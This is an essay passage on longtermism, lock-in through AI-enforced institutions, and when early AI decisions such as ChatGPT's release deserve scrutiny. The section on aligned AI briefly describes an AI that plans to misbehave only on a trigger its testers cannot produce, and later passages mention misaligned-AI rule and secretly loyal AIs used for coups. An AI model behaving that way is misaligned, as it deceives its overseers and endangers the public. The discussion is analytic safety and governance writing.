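The choices described so far have mattered for years or decades, and a few, such as railway gauges, for well over a century. Longtermists, who think people should care a great deal about the very distant future, ask whether any present choice could still make a difference in millions of years. The main objection is that its effects would wash out. In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) says the effects of an action wash out if it makes at most a negligible predictable difference to how good the world is after a given date. Such an action could still change the distant future completely, as long as no one had reason to expect the change to be for better or worse.

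In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, Schwitzgebel shows how quickly predictable effects might disappear. Suppose a donation today can help people in the distant future only through an unbroken chain of events, and the chain has a 50 percent chance of breaking each century. The chance that it is still intact is about one in 1,000 after a thousand years, and less than one in 10^1,000,000 after a billion years.

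Many people who accept this objection make an exception for human extinction because it is permanent. MacAskill thinks extinction is less exceptional than it looks. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. If none did, he thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. Preventing extinction would then mostly change who lives here rather than whether anyone does. The exception applies even less to an AI takeover, since the AIs would probably build their own civilisation. People who want to prevent a takeover for the sake of the far future must believe that this civilisation would be worse than a human one, so they already accept that events this century can predictably affect how good the future is.

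Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, answer the objection with what they call persistent states. These resemble David's absorbing states, except that the world might eventually leave them. If the world could soon settle into either of two persistent states, one much better than the other, an action that changes the odds between them has an effect that lasts as long as the states do. Extinction is one such state, and permanent rule by a dictator's AI might be another.

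### Persistent path dependence and lock-in

MacAskill develops this reply in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought. He looks for effects that meet three conditions:

- They could easily not have happened if history had gone differently.
- They can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's future.
- They predictably change the expected value of that future.

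Most effects fail at least one of these conditions. The compute threshold of 10^26 operations could easily have been different, but nobody expects it to last a thousand years. The Sun's expansion will change the Earth permanently, but no likely change in history would have prevented it. Counting in tens might meet the first two conditions if people did it forever, but it would hardly make the future better or worse.

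The usual word for such permanence is "lock-in", which Arthur applied to markets. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines it more broadly. A feature of the world is locked in at some moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes have a real chance afterwards. Suppose democracy and dictatorship each have a 50 percent chance of being the world's final form of government. An event that raised one of them to 95 percent would count as lock-in, even if the world went through several other forms of government first.

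MacAskill considers this definition, based on a fall in uncertainty, the best available but finds the word "lock-in" awkward. The word suggests a state that nobody can escape, but a ruler who could change the laws at any time and never wants to would have the same lasting effect. Defining lock-in as a state that persists causes other problems. An endless cycle of booms and busts might not count, while thousands of years of ordinary prosperity might, if described loosely enough. The uncertainty-based definition avoids these problems, but no clear line separates a "significant" fall in uncertainty from a smaller one. Lock-in then means a large amount of predictable path dependence, which MacAskill therefore treats as the main idea.

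### A constitution with an AI to interpret it

Laws usually change in meaning because judges with their own values have to apply them to cases the authors never considered. Nobody can ask the authors of the Bible about genetic engineering. Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would remove this limit. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. MacAskill describes how a dominant government could use it to preserve a constitution, and *AGI and Lock-in* supplies many of the details:

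1. The government trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal. The constitution's authors discuss many difficult cases with the AGI, so that it learns what they meant as well as what they wrote.
2. The government designs its military and police robots to obey the constitution, to consult the AGI when the meaning is unclear, and to stop anyone from building robots that would not.
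3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no local disaster can destroy them all, and compares them to correct random errors. If each copy of a digit has an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong only about 0.03 percent of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001 percent.
4. Working AIs have to keep learning about the world, which might gradually change their values. The government therefore restarts the original AGI from time to time to check them, and often resets them to an earlier, tested state.
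5. When an important new case comes up, the government starts several fresh copies of the original and gives them the same facts and arguments in different orders. If their answers depend on the order, something other than the constitution is influencing them, so they compare their reasoning before they decide.

MacAskill compares consulting the original AGI to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution. If the copies still disagreed, a cautious government could pick a safe option and keep its AIs away from the argument that had divided them. It could even ban philosophy or new technology so that fewer hard cases would arise. But a government that stopped technology too early might be unable to leave the Earth before the Sun made it uninhabitable.

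Finnveden and colleagues think that an institution like this, with unchallenged military and economic power, could last for millions of years and perhaps trillions. They argue only that it is feasible, not that anyone will build it. MacAskill adds that a single country could use the same method at home. Two rivals could also build AIs to enforce a treaty, if each could check how the other's AIs worked.

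### Other mechanisms

Very long lives would remove another source of change, because values and policies often shift when a ruler dies. MacAskill imagines that Stalin had uploaded his mind to a computer and filled the army, police and Politburo with copies of himself. The economist Bryan Caplan argued that succession was by far the largest cause of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But Finnveden and colleagues also cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer without ageing. A longer life would therefore probably do little for a ruler who could not also prevent coups and invasions.

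Values could also outlive the people who hold them if each generation designed the next. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AIs, with preferences chosen by their designers. A dictator would not need to spy on citizens designed to be loyal. Democracies could have a milder version of this problem. If moral progress depends on young people rejecting some of their parents' beliefs, a society that designed its successors to agree with it might stop progressing morally.

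People might also alter their own minds to make their beliefs or loyalties permanent. A religious believer could choose to become incapable of doubt, and a party member could prove their loyalty by making it irreversible. A preference would be especially hard to undo if it included a desire to keep it. These changes would affect the far future only if the people who altered themselves kept power for a very long time.

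MacAskill's remaining mechanisms make it less likely that something will disrupt a ruler's plans. New technology has often upset existing arrangements, as the printing press did when it helped Protestantism spread. Such disruption would end at technological maturity, when people have invented essentially everything they can. Advanced technology would also help rulers predict droughts, epidemics and the results of their own decisions.

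Concentrated power would remove outside competition. A world dictator could still choose to step down or to think carefully about what is right, but would have no opponents to push them to do either. MacAskill also worries that people who become dictators are unusually likely to be cruel.

Several powers could also coexist indefinitely if defence were much easier than attack. On Earth, castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage. Stars may be different, because an invading fleet would have to travel for years in plain view, and defenders could surround their star with dust that would destroy anything moving at nearly the speed of light. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that defenders would have the advantage, though he is not confident. If so, the first division of the stars could matter for as long as they shine, whether they went to whoever arrived first or to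 the highest bidder. Ideas could still spread between settlements, however, so their values might still change.

### Lock-in escape velocity

A government could start locking in its power before it had all these technologies. MacAskill imagines a world government that can very probably keep power for 10 years. It uses that time to make itself very likely to last another 20, then uses those 20 years to do the same for another 40. He calls this lock-in escape velocity, after the idea that people could live indefinitely if medicine extended their lives faster than they aged. The point of no return could therefore come long before anyone knew how to make an institution permanent.

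How long such a government lasts depends on whether it also becomes more secure. According to *Better Futures*, a government has a chance of lasting forever only if its yearly risk of losing power eventually falls faster than 1/t, where t is the time since it began. The table applies this condition to three invented cases.

| Risk of losing power | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | 1 million years | 1 billion years |
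| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% every century | 0.1% | almost zero | almost zero |
| 10% in each period, with periods of 10, 20, 40 years and so on | 48% | 17% | 6% |
| The same periods, but the risk halves each time (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on) | 81% | 81% | 81% |

A government would probably last much longer with each period doubling in length than under Schwitzgebel's constant risk, but if it faces a 10 percent risk in every period, it will almost certainly fall eventually. To last indefinitely, it must also keep reducing the risk per period.

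MacAskill suggests that the American founders may have started such a process without knowing it. Their liberal values have survived in recognisable form for about 250 years. If the United States were the first to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and used it to enforce institutions based on those values, the founders would have affected the very long run.

### The estimate of one third

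MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread, and a fall of this size does not mean that the future will probably be settled by 2100. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances. If one of these outcomes had an 80 percent chance by 2100, the variance would have fallen by 36 percent. The variance would also fall by a third, on average, if there were a one-in-three chance that events this century settled the matter completely and a two-in-three chance that they changed nothing.

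The figure is his own judgement rather than the output of a model, and it rests on several other judgements. He thinks AGI will probably arrive this century. When he wrote, the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance at 77 percent by 2045 and 90 percent by 2100. He also thinks it more likely than not that AGI will cause explosive technological progress. Such progress could turn a small lead into overwhelming power, give governments reasons to watch their populations closely, and let rulers live long enough to enjoy whatever they secured. He thinks some people would use such power to entrench themselves, because rulers have so often tried. For example, Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350.

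Even if the estimate is right, it does not show how much anyone can influence the outcome. Variance falls whenever the outcome becomes clearer, including when nobody could have changed it. Similarly, a late draw from a Pólya urn is informative but has little effect on the outcome.

### Why earlier regimes fell

Many rulers have wanted to keep their societies unchanged, but none has managed it for as long as arguments about lock-in envision. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, counts lock-in among the weaker parts of his case that this century could be the most important ever. He lists reasons societies have kept changing: rulers died, new generations replaced old ones, governments could not monitor everything, natural events disrupted societies, some governments wanted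 to improve their societies rather than preserve them, and other societies attacked. He thinks advanced technology could greatly weaken all of these causes except possibly the last.

MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably but always settles in one slot. A roulette ball stops because of friction, which anyone can measure, but the two sides disagree about whether history has anything like friction. In an earlier version of the idea, MacAskill compared society to molten glass that might soon cool and set. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, calls that version contentious.

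The failures of past regimes are good evidence that wanting permanence is not enough, but weaker evidence about governments with tools that nobody has had before. Even with such tools, a regime would have to remove every cause of change to last, because any that remained could bring it down. Schwitzgebel suspects that a very rigid system might fail to cope with some unforeseen danger, and doubts that anyone could bind creative and intelligent descendants forever. He calculates that an institution with even a 1 percent risk of ending every million years would have only a 0.004 percent chance of lasting a billion years. At that rate, though, it would have an even chance of lasting about 69 million years, so his argument is much stronger against effects lasting a billion years than against those lasting a few million.

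### Reliance on aligned AI

An AI-enforced constitution requires AI that reliably does what its designers intended, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge this but think a dominant government would face an easier version of the problem. It would need only human-level AI, and it could ban rival systems, so its own could be slow and expensive. It could also spend years testing its systems. Some tests would be impossible, because an AI could plan to misbehave only when it saw something its testers could not produce, such as the solution to a calculation beyond their computers. To guard against this, the government would need to supervise the AI closely or have a way to read its thoughts.

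They also argue that if people fail to solve alignment and build ever more capable AI anyway, the likely result is rule by misaligned AI rather than a return to ordinary politics. Such rule could last just as long. But AI could also be reliable enough to be useful, yet not reliable enough for a ruler to trust it with an army. Or its values could drift slowly over centuries, in which case the effects of the original constitution would fade after all.

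Lasting institutions might not differ much, either. If intelligent beings who thought hard enough about morality always reached similar conclusions, only governments that refused to think about it could preserve very different values. Early choices would then matter much less, just as the first draw matters little in an urn that always ends up half red.

### Rivals

Karnofsky thinks competition between societies is the source of change most likely to survive, because new technology does not obviously stop governments from attacking one another. He gives three reasons why this competition might still end. A country that automated research only a few months before its rivals might gain the equivalent of several centuries of progress, the major powers might agree to divide up the galaxy, or space settlements might be too hard to attack.

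How much a lead of a few months matters depends heavily on the speed of AI progress. A three-month lead does not make any laboratory dominant today, but it could be decisive if AI began to do years of research in weeks. But governments that saw this coming would have strong reasons to steal the leader's models, join forces against it or threaten war before its lead became decisive.

Even if competition continued, its result might be predictable. Karnofsky imagines a galaxy full of beings who do little except work and fight for resources, because beings who live differently lose out. Such a future would last, but it would not meet MacAskill's first condition if competition would lead to it whatever people chose now.

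Finnveden and colleagues make a more general argument for expecting lock-in eventually. If society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will almost certainly enter one sooner or later. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance is more than 99 percent within 5,000 years, but only about 10 percent within a century. This is a good reason to expect lock-in at some point, but not to expect it soon. If it comes in the year 5000, the effects of most of today's choices may have faded by then.

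### Which present choices would matter

On this argument, the most important choices concern who will control very powerful AI and whether they can make their control permanent. *Better Futures* warns that a few people could seize power using AI systems that are loyal to them personally, perhaps secretly. It suggests that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups. If that danger is real, checking for hidden loyalties would make the outside auditors that six American companies have agreed to hire far more valuable.

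The argument also makes the values that developers give to AI more important, since early AIs may help design later ones. It adds importance to decisions about whether AIs should have rights and who may claim resources in space, though few people currently treat these decisions as urgent.

*Beyond Existential Risk*, by MacAskill and Assadi, argues that values, institutions and shares of resources might be locked in this century. *Against Maxipok*, Forethought's summary of the paper, adds that people could influence what becomes locked in, when it happens, and whether it happens at all. MacAskill would often rather postpone decisions that could cause lock-in than make them now, and *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) proposes using escape velocity to do so. For example, the leading country could pause frontier AI development for one month and use the month to decide whether it needed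 another, or an international convention could write a constitution that expired after a year. One reader, Jacob Watts, replied that the comparison with a power-hungry government is imperfect, because such a government wants power throughout, whereas people who are deliberating may change their minds about whether to continue. Watts also pointed out that a series of ever longer constitutions could itself become a gradual form of lock-in.

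On this view, most of the choices that have shaped the AI industry so far would matter little for the far future, including whether laboratories use Nvidia's chips or Google's, whether the Model Context Protocol remains the standard, and whether a compute threshold is 10^25 or 10^26. These choices could matter only indirectly, for example if a rule's threshold determined whether anyone outside a laboratory learned about a dangerous model in time. Which laboratory leads would also matter little as long as the lead keeps changing hands, but it would become one of the most important facts if the company or country ahead at a particular moment could stay ahead permanently.

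## Whether early choices deserve special scrutiny

If a choice made this decade could settle for good who controls powerful AI, it seems to deserve more care than an ordinary business or policy decision. The same thought applies on a smaller scale to a chip design or a number in a statute that might last for twenty years. The argument for giving such choices special scrutiny has four premises:

1. Some early choices have large and lasting effects.
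2. People can recognise those choices while they can still change them.
3. Scrutiny makes the choices better.
4. The improvement is worth more than the scrutiny costs.

Scrutiny here means any deliberate effort beyond what the people making a choice would do anyway, such as asking outsiders to review it or publishing the reasons for it.

### Large and lasting effects

A few examples are enough to defend the claim that some early choices matter a lot. Light-water reactors and railway gauges are good ones, and Nvidia's decision to develop CUDA is probably another. But rivals and legislators have revised, copied or overtaken many other early choices in AI within a few years. Even MacAskill's estimate that a third of the variance in the future's value will disappear this century does not identify the choices responsible.

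A choice can also have a large and lasting effect without deserving scrutiny. A country may drive on the same side of the road for centuries, but the two sides are about equally good. The argument for scrutiny applies only to choices where one option is much better than another and the worse one would be hard to abandon.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The British researcher David Collingridge described the main obstacle to recognising such choices in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that while a technology is new, people can control it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

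Langdon Winner made a related claim in the same year, which Leach (2026) quotes at length in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*. Winner wrote that "by far the greatest latitude of choice exists the very first time" people introduce a technology, because equipment, investment and habit then fix the early decisions in place. One of his examples is a mechanical tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed. It suited large farms, which could afford it. By the time an organisation representing farm workers sued the university, the tomato industry had lost an estimated 32,000 jobs.

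If Collingridge and Winner are both right, people have the most freedom to shape a technology when they know the least about its effects. But that freedom does not always shrink as quickly as Winner suggests. In Arthur's model, either of two competing technologies can still win until one gets far enough ahead, and AI laboratories choose new chips every few years. Someone who waits a year for better evidence may therefore lose very little.

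Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, compared the dilemma with several decades of experience in managing environmental and safety risks and found that it was often milder than Collingridge thought. A new technology may have familiar risks. Engineers who design an unusual engine still know roughly what its exhaust will contain and what those gases do to people's lungs. In other cases, people know little about the risks but have plenty of control. Nobody could calculate every way a nuclear reactor or an airliner might fail, but competent organisations ran them, and engineers could add several layers of protection.

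The dilemma was more serious when a technology caused harm in a way scientists did not yet know about. Companies had been using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for decades before chemists realised in 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. The dilemma is also serious when the harm depends mostly on how people react to a technology, or when one name covers a loose collection of methods, as Parson says is the case with AI.

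Frontier AI has some features of the easier cases too. Companies train it in a few large data centres, much as utilities generate nuclear power in a few plants, and anyone can estimate how much electricity a planned data centre will use. It is much harder to predict what a billion users will do with a chatbot, or how rival companies and governments will respond to one.

### The release of ChatGPT

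ChatGPT's development suggests that people can fail to recognize important choices in time. OpenAI's staff began building it in early 2022, mainly to get feedback from conversations that would help them improve their language models. Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, reports that the first testers were unsure what to talk to it about. The company then tried to build chatbots for particular professions, but it lacked suitable training data. It returned to the general chatbot almost as a last resort, according to Greg Brockman, who admitted he had not known whether it would work. He later told Forbes, "None of us were that enamored by it" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

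OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free research preview to collect feedback and learn about its weaknesses (OpenAI, 2022). Some employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to a passage from The Atlantic that Willison (2023) reproduces. ChatGPT passed a million users within five days, more than ten times the highest guess. Altman said in January 2023 that he would have expected about a tenth of the excitement. A year after the launch, Brockman wrote that the team had expected the real excitement to come with GPT-4, Business Insider reported.

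Most of this evidence dates from after the launch, when executives may have enjoyed telling a story about an accidental success. OpenAI was also raising money at the time of the launch, although it told Kahn the timing was a coincidence. The bets are better evidence, because employees made them before they knew the result. Altman wrote on launch day that talking to computers in ordinary language would become very important. He was right about the direction of the technology, but does not seem to have realised that this release would do so much to popularise it.

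A careful reviewer in November 2022 might well have approved ChatGPT's release without much thought, because OpenAI was already selling similar models to programmers and could switch the chatbot off at any time. But switching it off would not have undone other people's reactions. Google reportedly declared a "code red" within weeks, and it would hardly have gone back to its old plans if OpenAI had withdrawn ChatGPT in January. A reviewer who asked only whether OpenAI could reverse its decision would therefore have missed why the decision mattered. A more useful question would have been what competitors would do if the product proved ten times as popular as expected, though any answer would have been a guess.

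The people responsible for scrutinising OpenAI's decisions had little chance to question the launch of ChatGPT. Many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice it. Helen Toner, a former director, testified in 2026 that the board learned about it from social media, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. Even if the board had been told beforehand, it might not have recognised the launch as an important choice.

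### Cluelessness

Even if someone at OpenAI had predicted exactly how popular ChatGPT would be, they would still have had trouble deciding whether releasing it was a good idea. Philosophers call a more general version of this worry cluelessness.

In a 2000 paper, James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman on a whim, and she turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Almost anything people do changes who meets whom, and so who is later born, and these effects may be far greater than the ones anyone can predict. Lenman concluded that the foreseeable results of an action tell us very little about whether it will do good overall.

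Hilary Greaves replied in 2016 that we can ignore many unseen effects. The bandit had no more reason to expect a tyrant among the woman's descendants than a great doctor, so he could ignore both possibilities. Greaves was more worried about cases in which people have specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects but don't know how to weigh them. The release of ChatGPT is such a case. It made governments and the public pay attention to AI, probably sooner than they otherwise would have, but it also intensified competition between laboratories. These effects do not cancel out merely because nobody knows how to compare them.

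One reply is that people can often see early how hard a choice will be to reverse, even if they can't tell where it will lead. Genus and Stirling list the warning signs that Collingridge used: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and a need for special infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, Herrera (2026) suggests similar signs for AI systems, such as whether other organisations have arranged their work around a system and how disruptive replacing it would be.

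These signs would have identified some important choices and missed others:

| Choice | What people could see at the time | Would the signs have flagged it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building light-water reactors | Expensive plants that take years to build | Yes |
| Signing computing contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars | Payments fixed for years ahead | Yes |
| Publishing a model's weights | Nobody can recall the copies | Yes |
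| Nvidia's launch of CUDA | A new software platform with few users | Probably not |
| OpenAI's release of ChatGPT | A free website that its owner could close | No |

High switching costs show that a choice is likely to last, but not which option is better. Even so, an official who has no idea whether light-water or gas-cooled reactors are better has a reason to try both before approving fifty of either. This does not fully answer Greaves, because waiting also has unpredictable effects, but it reduces the problem to comparing the likely downsides of a delay with the value of learning more, which people do fairly often.

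### Whether scrutiny improves choices

Extra attention can also make a choice worse, for example by producing a firm answer too early. Collingridge described the "Kehoe problem", named after the scientist who dominated research on lead in the environment in the 1930s. According to Genus and Stirling, Kehoe's findings determined the limit for safe exposure, and the limit was wrong. A limit backed by a leading expert can be harder to challenge than an admitted guess. The compute thresholds in AI laws could similarly be wrong and hard to challenge.

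Scrutiny can also favour the companies under examination. Leach studied six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. Leach argues that they used their descriptions of AI and its future to support some kinds of regulation and to make others sound impractical or even un-American. The problem is likely to be worst when a technology is new, because few people outside the industry understand it. Leach's evidence covers what witnesses told senators, not how their testimony affected legislation. Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI models by December 2026, so it is hard to tell how much the choice of witnesses mattered.

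Reviews can also disadvantage smaller companies. A mandatory $1 million audit would barely affect the leading laboratories, but a start-up might have to lay off several engineers to pay for it.

A review of early choices should include people who do not benefit from its result, and its conclusions should be easy to reopen. The need for these safeguards does not mean that scrutiny usually does harm.

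### What scrutiny costs

A hypothetical example shows when a review is worth its cost. Suppose someone must choose between two options, each equally likely to be the better one. A review costs 5 and raises their chance of choosing the better option from 50 to 70 percent.

| If the choice is wrong | Expected loss without a review | Expected loss with a review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It costs 100 for good | 50 | 30 + 5 = 35 |
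| Someone can undo it for 10 | 5 | 3 + 5 = 8 |

The review is worthwhile when the mistake is permanent, but not when it is easy to correct. It lowers the chance of a mistake by 20 percentage points, so giving up 5 units of value for it makes sense only if a mistake would lose more than 25. If the review were right only 55 percent of the time, it would just break even on the permanent choice.

Suppose there are 50 choices and only one is permanent. Reviewing the permanent choice saves 20 on average, and reviewing each of the others saves 2, for a total of 118. Fifty reviews cost 250, so reviewing everything wastes money. If a mistake on the permanent choice cost 1,000 instead of 100, the same reviews would save 298, which is more than they cost.

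Reviewing only the choices that look hard to reverse takes less work. Suppose a screening test that takes almost no effort picks out five choices, including the permanent one.

| Choices reviewed | Cost of a permanent mistake | Cost of the reviews | Expected saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 50 | 100 | 250 | 118 |
| All 50 | 1,000 | 250 | 298 |
| The five that the test flags | 100 | 25 | 28 |
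| The five that the test flags | 1,000 | 25 | 208 |

The test will sometimes miss the permanent choice, as Collingridge's warning signs would have missed CUDA. When it does, the five reviews save only 10 in total. If a permanent mistake causes a loss of 100, the test has to catch it at least five times out of six to be worthwhile. If the loss is 1,000, catching it one time in twelve is enough. Much of the disagreement about special scrutiny may therefore be disagreement about how bad the worst permanent mistake would be. Someone who thinks the far future is at stake will want reviews even if nobody is good at predicting which choices matter.

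Reviews take time, but sometimes they don't delay the project. When some scientists worried around 2000 that new particle colliders might trigger a reaction that destroyed the Earth, experts could assess the danger while the machines were still under construction. But a laboratory that spends three months reviewing a finished model may lose customers to a rival that does not. People may also fail to notice a reversible mistake immediately. Collingridge thought that the time it takes to discover an error mattered as well as the cost of the remedy, since a cheap correction after twenty years may come too late for many of the people affected.

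### Forms of scrutiny

The easiest form of scrutiny is to write down the reasons for a choice and keep them. Biden's order did not explain its compute threshold, so legislators who copied the threshold could not easily check whether the original reason still applied. A few sentences of explanation would have been enough. Records of what people expected are also valuable because they protect later researchers from hindsight bias. OpenAI employees' bets on how many users ChatGPT would attract are useful for this reason, though OpenAI could have learned more from them if employees had also recorded why they expected so few.

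Requiring officials to put their reasoning on record has had mixed results. Since 1970, American federal agencies have had to describe the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. Parson finds that such assessments have rarely guided decisions as their designers hoped, and have often become mostly procedural. In 1993, the Federal Reserve agreed to publish transcripts of its interest-rate meetings with a delay of about five years. The economists Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat later found signs that, as a result, less experienced members prepared more carefully but were also more inclined to agree with everyone else.

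The best-known precedent for outside review comes from genetics. In 1974, leading biologists called for a pause in certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Experts assessed the danger, and the work resumed under stricter laboratory rules, which the US government later relaxed as researchers gained experience. No disaster followed, and Parson cautiously counts this as a success but admits that people may simply have been lucky. The experiments may also never have been very dangerous. More recently, in 2014, the US government stopped funding some experiments that could make viruses more transmissible. It lifted the pause in 2017, but scientists still disagree about whether the work is worth the risk.

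These reviews were fairly easy to enforce because governments paid for much of the research and the scientists mostly knew one another. Competing companies pay for most frontier AI research, so outside reviewers of AI need a legal right to information, or at least a promise of notice before a launch.

Expiry dates force legislators to look at a rule again. When Congress passed the Patriot Act in 2001, it set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and renewed the other two several times before letting them lapse in 2020. Congress also put a ten-year limit on its 1994 ban on many semi-automatic weapons, and did not renew it. An expiry date does not guarantee a careful second decision, but it makes inaction favor the rule's opponents. Normally a rule survives if legislators can't agree, whereas an expiring rule disappears. This makes expiry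 dates risky for protections that would be needed most when legislators are divided.

Scheduled updates carry less of this risk, because the old rule stays in force until somebody changes it. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs and to have experts reassess the evidence regularly. By 1992 they had agreed to end production in rich countries by 1996. Scheduled reviews worked less well for lead in the air. Since 1977, American law has required the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main air-quality limits every five years, but the agency left its 1978 limit for lead unchanged until 2008. It then cut the limit by 90 percent, after a court had ordered a review.

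*LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Weil, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) describes three obstacles to updating AI laws. Companies dislike unpredictable changes, legislators fear that an agency will stretch the law too far, and the agency may lack the expertise. It recommends a fixed timetable, a clause that limits what updates may cover, and a named body with enough staff and data. It also warned that Californian bills would probably leave out updating unless somebody championed it. Less than six months later, California enacted SB 53, which provides only for recommended updates.

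Sometimes the best precaution is to keep a rival option available. In 2020, the American government backed six potential COVID-19 vaccines of three different types. By the end of that year, regulators had authorised two of them, both based on messenger RNA, while a third, from Sanofi and GSK, had to be reformulated because it worked poorly in older adults. If the government had backed only that one, vaccination would have started much later. Genus and Stirling point out that spreading money over several options gives up some economies of scale. In AI, supporting alternatives need not be expensive while they are still small. The Canadian institute that supported a few neural-network researchers from 2004 spent very little compared with the industry that followed.

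### Correcting mistakes instead of predicting them

Some people, including Collingridge, have rejected the search for decisive moments altogether. He thought that people should expect to be wrong, prefer decisions that are easy to correct, and keep looking for errors after a technology has become established. Following the political scientist Charles Lindblom, he favoured small steps, and he wanted people to avoid decisions that did not allow them. Genus and Stirling find that researchers cite his dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work.

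*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) takes a similar view of AI regulation. Companies change their behaviour in response to each new rule, so nobody can predict all its effects. Regulators should therefore treat a rule as an experiment, watch what happens and revise it. The advantage in a case like ChatGPT is that a government that can respond within months does not need to know beforehand which product will take off.

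The invented example also supports it. The permanent choice has an expected loss of 50 without a review and 35 with one. If someone could instead make the choice reversible, so that undoing a mistake meant a loss of only 10, the expected loss would fall to 5 plus any loss from making the change. Making the choice reversible would then be better than reviewing it if the change added a loss of less than 30.

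But some choices can't be made reversible. Once a laboratory has published a model's weights, it cannot get them back. Parson gives the example of gene-editing kits that hobbyists could buy for about $200. Governments can act before such tools spread or hope that people use them well, but they have few other options. Parson also warns that letting regulation catch up with harm succeeds only if natural systems don't suddenly collapse in the meantime. Paz acknowledges that some paths become irreversible, and that the timing of a rule can then matter as much as its content.

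Correcting a mistake also requires someone with the power and the desire to do it. The companies that profit from a mistake will defend it, and Genus and Stirling criticise Collingridge for not explaining how the people harmed by it would get a say. They add that small steps may be too slow for a problem as large and urgent as climate change. Constant revision also makes companies less willing to invest, because they do not know what the rules will be.

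Both approaches start from how hard a choice would be to undo, but they differ on where to direct effort after that. A legislature setting a compute threshold would probably gain more by letting an agency change the number than by spending another year working out the right one. But a laboratory cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, so if the model might help someone make a biological weapon, any review has to happen before release.
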